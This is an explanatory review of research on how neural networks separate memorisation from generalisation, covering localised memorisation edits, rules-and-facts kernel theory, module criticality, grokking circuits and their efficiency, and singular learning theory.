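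For claims about generalisation, matching components across networks by function seems the best starting point. A researcher could set a test in advance, such as a minimum share of attention to the preceding token, and use it to select attention heads in a network trained from a new random seed. Ablating those heads would show whether they affect the generalisation gap there too. But such matches can be too easy to find, since any network that copies text must contain something that copies. Similar timing or connections would be stronger evidence, because a network could solve the task without them.

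## Can memorising parts be separated from generalising parts?

Even if a network has no unique circuit, researchers can test whether particular parts of it govern generalisation. If some parts store individual examples and others carry out the general computation, removing the parts that store examples should destroy recall of those examples but leave performance on new data intact. Researchers usually try this on networks they have forced to memorise, by giving some training examples wrong labels or by repeating some passages of text many times.

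### Confining memorisation to chosen neurons

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, first looked for a layer that held the memorised labels. They trained image networks with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, then rewound one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images the wrong labels it had learned. Retraining had not included those images, so the other layers must have held the information about their wrong labels.

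They then searched for individual channels (feature maps). For a given image, they switched off the channel that mattered most to that image and least to the rest of the training set, and repeated this until the prediction changed. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they had to switch off 5.1 channels on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were spread over several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image.

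These counts are only weak evidence that memories are stored in a few places. If the network classifies mislabelled images by smaller margins, a smaller disturbance will change its answer wherever the memory is stored.

Better evidence comes from a training method that Maini and colleagues call example-tied dropout. A fixed share of the units in each layer is always active. Each training example also has its own small set of extra units, which are active only when that example is in the batch. After training, the researchers switched off all the extra units. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after:

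| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |

Recall of the wrong labels almost disappeared and test accuracy rose slightly, as one would expect if the extra units only stored examples. Lower capacity doesn't explain the result, because a sparse network with 40 per cent of the parameters still fitted 99.8 per cent of the wrong labels.

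On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between correctly labelled training images and test images narrowed from 20.6 to 8.1 percentage points. But 9.1 of those 12.5 points came from lower training accuracy and 3.4 from higher test accuracy. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset, so the extra units had also stored some legitimate exceptions.

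The experiment establishes that training can keep memorisation apart from generalisation. It doesn't establish that an ordinary network does so by itself.

### Directions that few examples use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a separation in networks trained in the usual way. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is often sharply curved, because a small change to the relevant weights is enough to spoil the recall. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise reports that when an image generator starts to memorise, the images it copies have higher curvature than those it doesn't.

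Averaging over many examples reverses the picture. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and one memorised example has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other example uses. The average curvature along that direction is 0.01. If every example has a curvature of 1 along some shared direction, the average there is 1. The memorising direction is then 100 times sharper for its own example but 100 times flatter on average. (Flatness here describes directions within one network, whereas the complexity measure of the same name compares whole solutions.)

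A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a full table of its curvature would have $10^{12}$ entries. Merullo and colleagues use a cheaper approximation called K-FAC:

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information, a standard measure of average curvature. The activity entering the matrix is $a$, and the gradient of the loss at its output is $g$. $A$ describes the directions that inputs usually take, and $G$ describes the output directions that affect the loss most. Together they have only two million entries. The method computes the gradients using labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so it needs no labelled data.

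The next step splits the weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces, one for each pair of an eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and an eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Each piece takes the component of the input along $v_j$ and produces an output along $u_i$. Its strength in the trained network is $u_i^\top W v_j$, and its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers keep the pieces with the highest curvature until these account for a chosen share of the total estimated curvature, and delete the rest.

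For example, if the eigenvalues of $G$ are 3 and 1 and those of $A$ are 4 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. A 60 per cent threshold keeps only the first piece, and an 80 per cent threshold keeps the first two.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and edited two weight matrices per layer in three of its 32 layers. To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 tokens exactly. They also tested famous historical quotations. They measured perplexity on other text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

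| Edit to the 7B model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual parameters to switch off. It worked well on passages similar to those on the list but much less well on quotations. K-FAC chose directions without such a list, although the researchers used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit. A single K-FAC edit suppressed both kinds of text, which suggests that many memories share a signature in the weights.

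Curvature may not be the only way to find the memorising parts. The singular-value method uses no data and removes the components that contribute least to a weight matrix, and it did about as well on this model. On a smaller model with one billion parameters, though, K-FAC left 27.7 per cent of quotations intact, compared with 39.6 per cent for the singular-value method.

The edit made the model somewhat worse at language modelling. The rise in perplexity amounts to about 0.18 nats per token, so the edit damaged something the model used on other text.

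The image results are cleaner. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, then edited its first and last layers. After the edit, the model gave the memorised label to 3.5 per cent of the mislabelled training images, down from 81.6 per cent. It classified 66.5 per cent of them correctly, up from 10.5 per cent, even though their correct labels were never in the training data. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

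Recall of training labels fell while accuracy on new images rose, so the edit specifically narrowed the generalisation gap and didn't just change the network's overall ability to classify images. But the same architecture trained without wrong labels reached 77.2 per cent, so the edit recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

### What else the edit removes

The edit also affected skills that lie somewhere between recitation and reasoning. Merullo and colleagues measured how much of its original performance the language model kept on different kinds of task:

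| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One school problem was to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. But on a test of true-or-false expressions, its accuracy rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent. It recalled common facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as the original did, while its accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78 per cent.

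The model may have lost accuracy in arithmetic because it had memorised many small sums, or because it computes them with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for other text. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to know which. If it does compute them, the deleted directions included some that generalise to new sums. Directions with low average curvature are those the model uses on few inputs, but a rarely used direction can still carry out a general rule.

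A successful edit also doesn't identify the parts that explain generalisation. This edit left 29 layers and every attention head untouched, and what remained included everything the model needs to process text. Deleting the memorising directions shows that recall depended on them and that most reasoning didn't. Removing some of the high-curvature directions probably wouldn't identify the generalising parts either, because training examples use those directions too, so performance would fall on both training data and new data.

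### The effect of the layer and the data

K-FAC only approximates curvature, so exact curvature could give a different result. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated the exact curvature for each layer of ResNet-20, a small image network. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained the network until it fitted all the images, including the noise.

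In the first layer, the top 45 or so directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on both the training photographs and new ones, while the network labelled fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images correctly. Guessing would get 10 per cent, so some memorisation of the noise images remained. In the last layer, accuracy on all three sets rose together as the researchers restored more directions, and no number of directions gave high accuracy on the photographs but low accuracy on the noise images.

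In another network, they gave 10 per cent of the real photographs wrong labels. When they computed curvature from correctly labelled images only, the leading directions favoured the true task. Including mislabelled images weakened the separation in one of the later layers, and the separation failed when they edited all the layers together. To separate memorisation from generalisation cleanly, a researcher may therefore need to know in advance which examples the network has memorised. This makes it harder to regard the two sets of directions as fixed parts of the network.

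Bernstein and colleagues also found a case in which removing low-curvature directions improved a more abstract kind of generalisation. They trained small transformers to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. When the training set contained a limited number of rules, the models first learned to handle unfamiliar rules, then got worse at this as they memorised the familiar ones. Deleting low-curvature directions from the second feed-forward block recovered about half of the lost ability but reduced accuracy on the familiar rules. The same edit to the adjacent attention layer only made performance worse.

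### Memories that reuse general mechanisms

Wrong labels and noise images may be unusually easy to remove because they have little in common with the rest of the data. To compare artificial examples with more natural ones, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained language models on 20,000 short stories plus 100 texts repeated 128 times. In one version the repeated texts were ordinary stories, and in the other they had strings of random tokens attached. The researchers then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated texts.

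One gradient-based search method removed the random strings with little harm to the model. It was much less effective on ordinary stories, and removing them did more damage to the model's predictions on new stories. Ghosal and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear model, gradient descent settles on a solution that memorises text by reusing the features that already serve general prediction, rather than keeping it in a separate space.

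Forcing a separation during training didn't help at first. Ghosal and colleagues let repeated texts change only one group of neurons, the memorising neurons, and all other texts change only another, the general neurons. The model learned less well because the general neurons were not updated on the repeated texts. Switching off the memorising neurons also hurt performance on new text, increasingly so as training went on, because the two groups had adapted to each other even though they learned from different data.

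Ghosal and colleagues got better results with a version of example-tied dropout, which they tested on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. All texts trained a shared group of neurons, and each repeated text also switched on its own small set. Switching off the text-specific neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, and the model still predicted new text as well as an ordinarily trained one. So the entanglement in ordinary models comes at least partly from their training, and generalisation doesn't require it.

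Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, examined what entanglement looks like inside a network. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5 per cent of the training problems. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct sum for nearly all of these problems, although it had only ever seen wrong answers to them. Only after step 5,000 did it begin to produce the memorised errors. (In grokking, the order is the other way round.)

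The correct sum didn't disappear from the network after that. Du and colleagues read off the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. On the memorised problems, the second-to-last readout favoured the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. The final layer almost always favoured the memorised digit.

A second task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. Some questions in the training data had a wrong name as the answer. When Du and colleagues erased the information about Drew from the model's internal state, the model got worse at giving the wrong answers it had memorised, although it could have stored these without identifying Drew. Its accuracy on new questions fell by more.

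They also extracted circuits for both kinds of answer, and the generalising circuits appeared to be subsets of the memorising ones. Circuits selected by estimated effect can be unreliable, but the experiment on Drew supports the same conclusion using a different method.

If the parts used for generalisation are a subset of those used for recall, only recall can be removed separately. Damaging the additional parts should harm only recall, but damaging the shared parts harms both. Du and colleagues confirmed this on the addition task. After the model memorised the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, one neuron's activity on that sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, although its responses to other sums kept the same general pattern. When the researchers replaced a later layer's neuron activity with values from the model before memorisation, recall of the wrong answers collapsed, but accuracy on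 new sums stayed at or near 100 per cent.

This clearly separates two behaviours, but the same neurons serve both, and the memory lies in small changes to how they respond to particular inputs. Switching off such a neuron would remove its general function along with the memory. The models were also tiny, with at most eight layers, and their tasks were artificial.

### Stopping recall without erasing the memory

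Separation is also difficult because a model can lose the ability to start reciting a passage while still storing it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for separate circuits for starting and continuing recitation. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, could recite perfectly, and shortened each prompt until removing one more token would make the model depart from the memorised text.

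The circuit for starting to recall a memorised passage had 141 edges, 0.43 per cent of the total, and one circuit for continuing had only 14. Each was then tested on the other's task. Disrupting the starting circuit midway through a passage reduced accuracy on the next memorised token from 97 to about 13 per cent, as much as disrupting the whole model would have. But disrupting the 14-edge circuit had only 41 per cent of the full effect on whether recall started, and disrupting a larger continuing circuit had 73 per cent. No single recall circuit therefore worked equally well for both tasks.

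In other kinds of text, disrupting the 14-edge circuit stopped most recitation of computer code, emails and web pages, but using the circuits to cause recitation worked much less well. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the circuits which block recall may simply promote other tokens. The results also depended on the activity they patched in, and the experiments mostly failed when they used zeros or averages instead. They propose that a small trigger starts the recitation and that the content is spread more widely.

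Research on image generators supports the same conclusion. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) reported that switching off a few neurons, often just one, stopped Stable Diffusion from copying a particular training image. They noted that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the model carry it out. *Finding DoRI* (2025) disputed that the memories are local. It reported that other text inputs, scattered widely through the space of possible prompts, could still bring back the "removed" images, and that different pruning methods chose inconsistent sets of weights for the same image.

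If an edit only disables the trigger for a memory, most of the memory is still there, so good performance afterwards is weak evidence about whether memory and generalisation occupy different parts. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own edit. They don't claim that it erased any memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### Why one network may need both

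Many tasks require learning both rules and exceptions. A model of English has to learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also memorise that the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical version of this problem. The inputs are random $d$-dimensional vectors. A fixed rule labels a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the training examples by whether a weighted sum of the input's components is positive or negative. The remaining labels are coin flips, which stand for facts. The learner isn't told which examples follow the rule, and it must both apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts it has seen.

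A linear classifier can't do both well, because it has only one set of weights. If those weights match the rule exactly, it gets only half of the facts right. A kernel method has more room. It stores a coefficient for each training example and predicts by adding these up, weighted by how similar each example is to the new input. In the limit of many dimensions, Farné and colleagues show that a broad class of these methods behaves as if the similarity were

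$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is 1 when an input meets itself and typically around $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ for two different inputs. With 10,000 dimensions, $\rho$ is then about $\pm 0.01$ and $\rho^2$ about 0.0001. The linear term adds up many weak contributions from different examples, which is how the model learns the rule. The squared term is almost zero unless the model has seen that exact input before, so it can store individual labels without disturbing predictions for new ones.

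The balance between these terms matters. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty on large weights. With squared loss, the rule-learning error is lowest when

$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

as long as this doesn't require a negative penalty. If 10 per cent of the labels are facts and $\mu_1 = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.94. A model with $\mu_\star^2 = 0.94$ needs no penalty at all. It recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel in this class can with squared loss. With $\mu_\star^2 = 0.5$, the best penalty is 0.44, and the model forgets some of the facts. With $\mu_\star^2$ above 0.94, it recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

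Since $\lambda$ and $\mu_\star^2$ appear only as a sum, the memorising component helps the model learn the rule in the same way as a penalty would. It absorbs the exceptions, which would otherwise distort the linear part. Deleting this component after training would hardly change any prediction on new inputs, but leaving it out from the start would make the rule harder to learn. A stronger penalty could make up for its absence, but the model would then lose the facts. Ablating parts of a trained network can therefore miss a part that helped it learn to generalise.

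When there are twice as many rule-following examples as dimensions and 10 per cent of the examples are facts, the best kernel with squared loss recalls every fact and gets 20.8 per cent of new labels wrong. The best possible method for learning the rule alone gets 20.1 per cent wrong. The gap matters more with more data, because the kernel's error is inversely proportional to only the square root of the number of examples, while the best possible error is inversely proportional to the number itself.

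The theory covers fixed features and random inputs, so Farné and colleagues also tested trained networks on photographs. The networks had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorise random labels for photographs of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training images. The researchers trained each network, froze everything except its final layer, and refitted that layer with different penalties. With untrained features, the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. Features from a trained two-layer network reduced this trade-off, and those from a four-layer network eliminated it, so the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs also got every car label right.

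A single linear layer read both the rule and the facts from the same set of features, so one network can handle both without a separate module for each. The experiment didn't test whether particular units or directions within those features served only the rule or only the facts. Farné and colleagues don't know how training produced such features, or whether depth was the cause.

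## Are the two explanations rivals?

An explanation based on parts and one based on complexity can describe the same effect. In the model of Farné and colleagues, for example, the memorising component acts like a penalty on large weights. The two explanations are rivals only if they lead to different answers to the same question, such as which of two networks will generalise better.

### A complexity measure built from modules

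Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turned the rewinding experiments of Zhang, Bengio and Singer into a complexity measure. They move one module's weights part of the way back to their starting values, add random noise to them and leave the other modules trained. The module's criticality is

$$\mu_i = \min_{\alpha_i,\,\sigma_i}\ \frac{\alpha_i^2\,\|\theta_i^F - \theta_i^0\|^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

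where the minimum covers only the settings that keep the average training error at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. Here $\theta_i^0$ and $\theta_i^F$ are the module's starting and trained weights, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The share of the training movement that the module keeps is $\alpha_i$, so 0 means fully rewound and 1 means fully trained.

Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. The first needs to keep only a tenth of that movement and withstands noise of 0.1, which gives a criticality of $0.1^2 \times 100 / 0.1^2 = 100$. The second needs to keep nine tenths and withstands noise of only 0.02, which gives $0.9^2 \times 100 / 0.02^2$, or about 200,000. They moved the same distance, but their criticality differs by a factor of about 2,000.

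The criticality of the whole network is the sum over its modules. This sum appears in a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is centred on the starting weights:

$$R[f] \le \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac14\,\mu + \ln\frac{m}{\delta} + \tilde O(1)}{m-1}}$$

A module that still works when its weights are moved close to their starting values and a lot of noise is added contributes little to the distance between the prior and the trained solution. The bound requires moving and perturbing all the modules at once, but the experiments measure them one at a time. The bound also relies on a conjecture that moving the weights back and adding noise never improves test error.

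Chatterji and colleagues conclude that this total, not the number of critical modules, controls generalisation. In the example, a thousand modules like the first would together add only half as much to the total as the second does alone. But the researchers drew their conclusion from the form of the bound and ran no experiment comparing the total with a count of critical modules.

They did test whether the total ranks architectures correctly, by training nine networks on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Kendall's rank correlation between criticality and the generalisation gap was 0.55 on both, while the best of the other measures scored 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. Part of this success was easy to achieve on CIFAR-10, because two of the nine networks were fully connected and had gaps at least three times as large as the rest. Any measure that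 separates those two from the convolutional networks gets 14 of the 36 pairs right. Among the seven convolutional networks, criticality ranked 14 of 21 pairs correctly.

When only the width changed, criticality ranked every pair of networks in the wrong order, as did all the other measures tested. Across four versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap fell from 6.27 to 2.88 percentage points as the network widened, while criticality rose from about 100,000 to 670,000. The bound is also vacuous for the nine networks. Even the lowest criticality among them, 170,000, makes the square-root term about 0.92 with 50,000 training images, and the threshold $\epsilon$ adds another 0.1, which takes the total above 1.

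Module criticality is a complexity measure that researchers obtain by examining a network's parts, so it combines the two approaches. But the parts matter only for calculating the total, so the bound would be the same if the most critical module were the last layer instead of the first.

### A circuit for modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted its training pairs perfectly but got almost all the others wrong. After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is a typical case of grokking.

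They then worked out how the trained network does the sum:

1. It turns each number $a$ into a position on a circle, given by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does this for five values of $k$, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine the positions of $a$ and $b$, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the position of $a+b$.
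3. For each possible answer $c$, the last layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and adds up the results for the five frequencies. Each cosine equals 1, its highest value, when $c$ is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle but would leave almost no margin for error. With $k=14$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores about 1.4.

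The evidence for this circuit is unusually complete. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing their outputs with that formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any one key frequency from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions that carry the key frequencies, a sine and a cosine for each, the network did worse than guessing.

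Because the researchers knew the circuit, they could track its development by measuring, throughout training, how well the network did with only the key frequencies and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised and did not use the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. Amir showed that a late jump in accuracy alone is not evidence of a new circuit, but here the researchers could detect the circuit thousands of epochs before the jump.

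The circuit doesn't explain why the network replaced a memorised solution that already fitted every training pair. One clue from Nanda and colleagues is that the sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit was forming and dropped sharply when test loss did. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

### Why training favours the general circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this clue into a theory. Training with weight decay minimises

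$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the norm of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the first term by making its correct answers score higher, which usually takes larger weights. The second term pushes the weights down. A circuit is efficient if it produces a high score for the right answer with a small norm. If one circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce a given score and another needs 40, their penalties are in the ratio 9 to 16. Training can then lower the loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

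In this theory, grokking needs three conditions: one circuit generalises and another memorises, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of the circuits. When all three conditions held, test loss fell after a delay. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when the network learned both tables at the same speed, test loss fell without a delay.

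The theory can be tested by varying the size of the training set. A general circuit for addition already handles any new pair, so its efficiency should not depend on the size of the set. A memorising circuit has to store each new pair, so it should need a larger norm as the set grows. The same reasoning applies to description length. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

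To test the claim about efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained on random labels to get memorising networks. To get general ones, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95 per cent of the output came from the trigonometric components that Nanda and colleagues had identified. At a fixed output score, the norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the general ones, although it varied a lot between random seeds.

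A second prediction was that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the networks had seen no new examples. They call this ungrokking. The change was sharp, and it happened at the same subset size however strong the weight decay was, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also appeared on many of the other tasks they tried.

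They also expected that, near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. In at least six of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, test accuracy rose late and only partway, in one case to 83 per cent. This is weaker support, because the theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them.

The two explanations depend on each other here. The circuit is what the network learned, and its efficiency explains why it replaced the memorised answers. Varma and colleagues could not have checked that they were measuring the norm of a general solution without knowing the circuit. But the idea that a network might unlearn the circuit when the training set shrinks comes from efficiency, not from the description of the circuit.

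### How far the weight norm explains grokking

The theory's main weakness, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay grokked even though their weight norm rose throughout training. It concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking. The result refutes the idea that generalising solutions always have smaller norms than the starting weights. It doesn't directly test efficiency, which compares the norms of two circuits that produce the same score. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow.

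*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that two other penalties had the same effect on grokking as ordinary weight decay. One penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and the other favours low-rank weight matrices. So grokking may depend on some broader form of simplicity, of which a small Euclidean norm is one version.

Other work varies the regularisation directly. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, with 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. The runs fall into four groups, and the table gives one example of each:

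| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the training pairs and never generalises | 0.87 | 0.000033 |
| Groks (90% test accuracy at step 8,300) | 2.36 | 0.00012 |
| Fits the training pairs, then forgets them | 1.43 | 0.0012 |
| Never fits the training pairs | 28.7 | 0.00019 |

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the trigonometric structure forms. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests causation more directly by rescaling the weights after every step to hold their norm at a chosen multiple of its value at grokking. It concludes that the norm controls how long grokking is delayed.

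*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) identifies more precisely which weights have to shrink. After a network has fitted its training data, its parameters can change slightly in many directions without affecting its training outputs. Weight decay normally removes the weight along these directions, but some learning rules that don't follow the gradient of the loss can hold weight there. Networks trained with several such rules fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. Across nine configurations with three seeds each, the amount of weight left along these directions completely separated the networks that grokked from those that did not.

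The same paper compares two kinds of circuit for addition modulo 31, one concentrated in fewer neurons and one spread across more. When the researchers removed neurons greedily, the concentrated circuit still worked after losing 23 and the distributed one after losing 61. Both generalised, so a preference for small weights can explain why a network generalises without determining whether the resulting circuit is easy to locate.

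Complexity doesn't fully determine what the circuit contains. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later work proved that the trigonometric solution has the largest possible margin, which gives another reason why training might favour it. But the paper also reports that networks with different training settings learn different circuits for the same task, and that one-layer fully connected networks use many more frequencies than one-layer transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice of frequencies by a lottery among the random starting weights, much like the lucky units in the work of Edelman and colleagues. In that account, weight decay later removes the noise around the selected features.

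A theory can also account for the delay without mentioning circuits. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent with Weight Decay* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) splits a network's error on new data into three components, which depend on the quality of the training data, how well the network fits it, and how much the learned function varies around the training points. Generalisation comes late if the network fits the data before this variation has decreased. The result covers a broad class of networks trained with squared loss and gives sufficient conditions for a delay. But it would apply equally to a network that adds numbers by a different method, so it can't replace a description of the circuit.

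All these results concern small networks on tasks with one clear rule. Varma and colleagues point out that the sharp jump depends on there being only two groups of circuits, one general and one memorising. A language model has many circuits that each handle part of the task, and efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit fits the training data.

### Singular learning theory

The weight norm is a crude measure of simplicity because it changes when a network stores the same function differently. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how many nearby parameter settings work almost as well as the trained one. Let $V(t)$ be the share of settings near a solution whose loss is within $t$ of the best possible. For small $t$, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

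$$V(t) \approx c\,t^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If the loss is $w^2$ for a single parameter $w$, reducing $t$ by a factor of 100 narrows the range of good values by a factor of 10, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the range narrows by a factor of only 3.2, so $\lambda = 1/4$. A model with $d$ parameters that all matter in the ordinary way has $\lambda = d/2$, and redundant parameters lower the figure. The coefficient also has a meaning in terms of description length. Each time the tolerated loss halves, specifying a good enough setting takes $\lambda$ more bits.

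The theory treats training as Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting given the data. With $n$ training examples, the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

$$n L + \lambda \ln n$$

receives the most probability, where $L$ is the region's average loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a learning coefficient 50 higher. With 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 and the extra complexity costs 460, so the simpler solution is more probable. With 100,000 examples, the better fit is worth 1,000 and the complexity costs 576, so the more accurate solution is more probable. The theory can thus describe a sudden switch from one solution to another as data are added.

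Researchers can also measure the complexity of a single identifiable component, such as an attention head, by calculating the coefficient while varying only that component's weights. But the values for separate components need not add up to the value for the whole. If the loss is $(w_1 + w_2)^2$, each parameter has a coefficient of 1/2 on its own, and the two together also have a coefficient of 1/2, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

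Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, because its theorems apply to almost any smooth model with redundant parameters, including models biased towards complicated functions. For example, a one-parameter model might output the same constant $c$ for every input. If it computes $c = \theta^3$, the function $c=0$ has a learning coefficient of 1/6 and $c=1$ has one of 1/2. If it computes $c = 1 + \theta^3$, the two values swap. The available functions are the same in both cases, but which one counts as simpler depends on how the parameter produces the function. Skalse's own example is a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials and, on this argument, is biased towards complicated ones over simple ones.

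Skalse therefore prefers the explanation given by Valle Pérez and colleagues, which relies on the architecture's bias towards simple functions. A further objection is that the theorems hold in the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why models generalise.

In reply, Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, and Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data, which Murfet agrees the theory doesn't answer. Murfet does think it makes the second question more precise. For a network drawn at random from the probable parameter settings, the expected error on new data is roughly

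$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n}$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest loss in the region and $\nu$ measures how much the fit varies between probable settings. The question then becomes why real networks on real data have low values of all three quantities. Skalse accepted this as a useful step.

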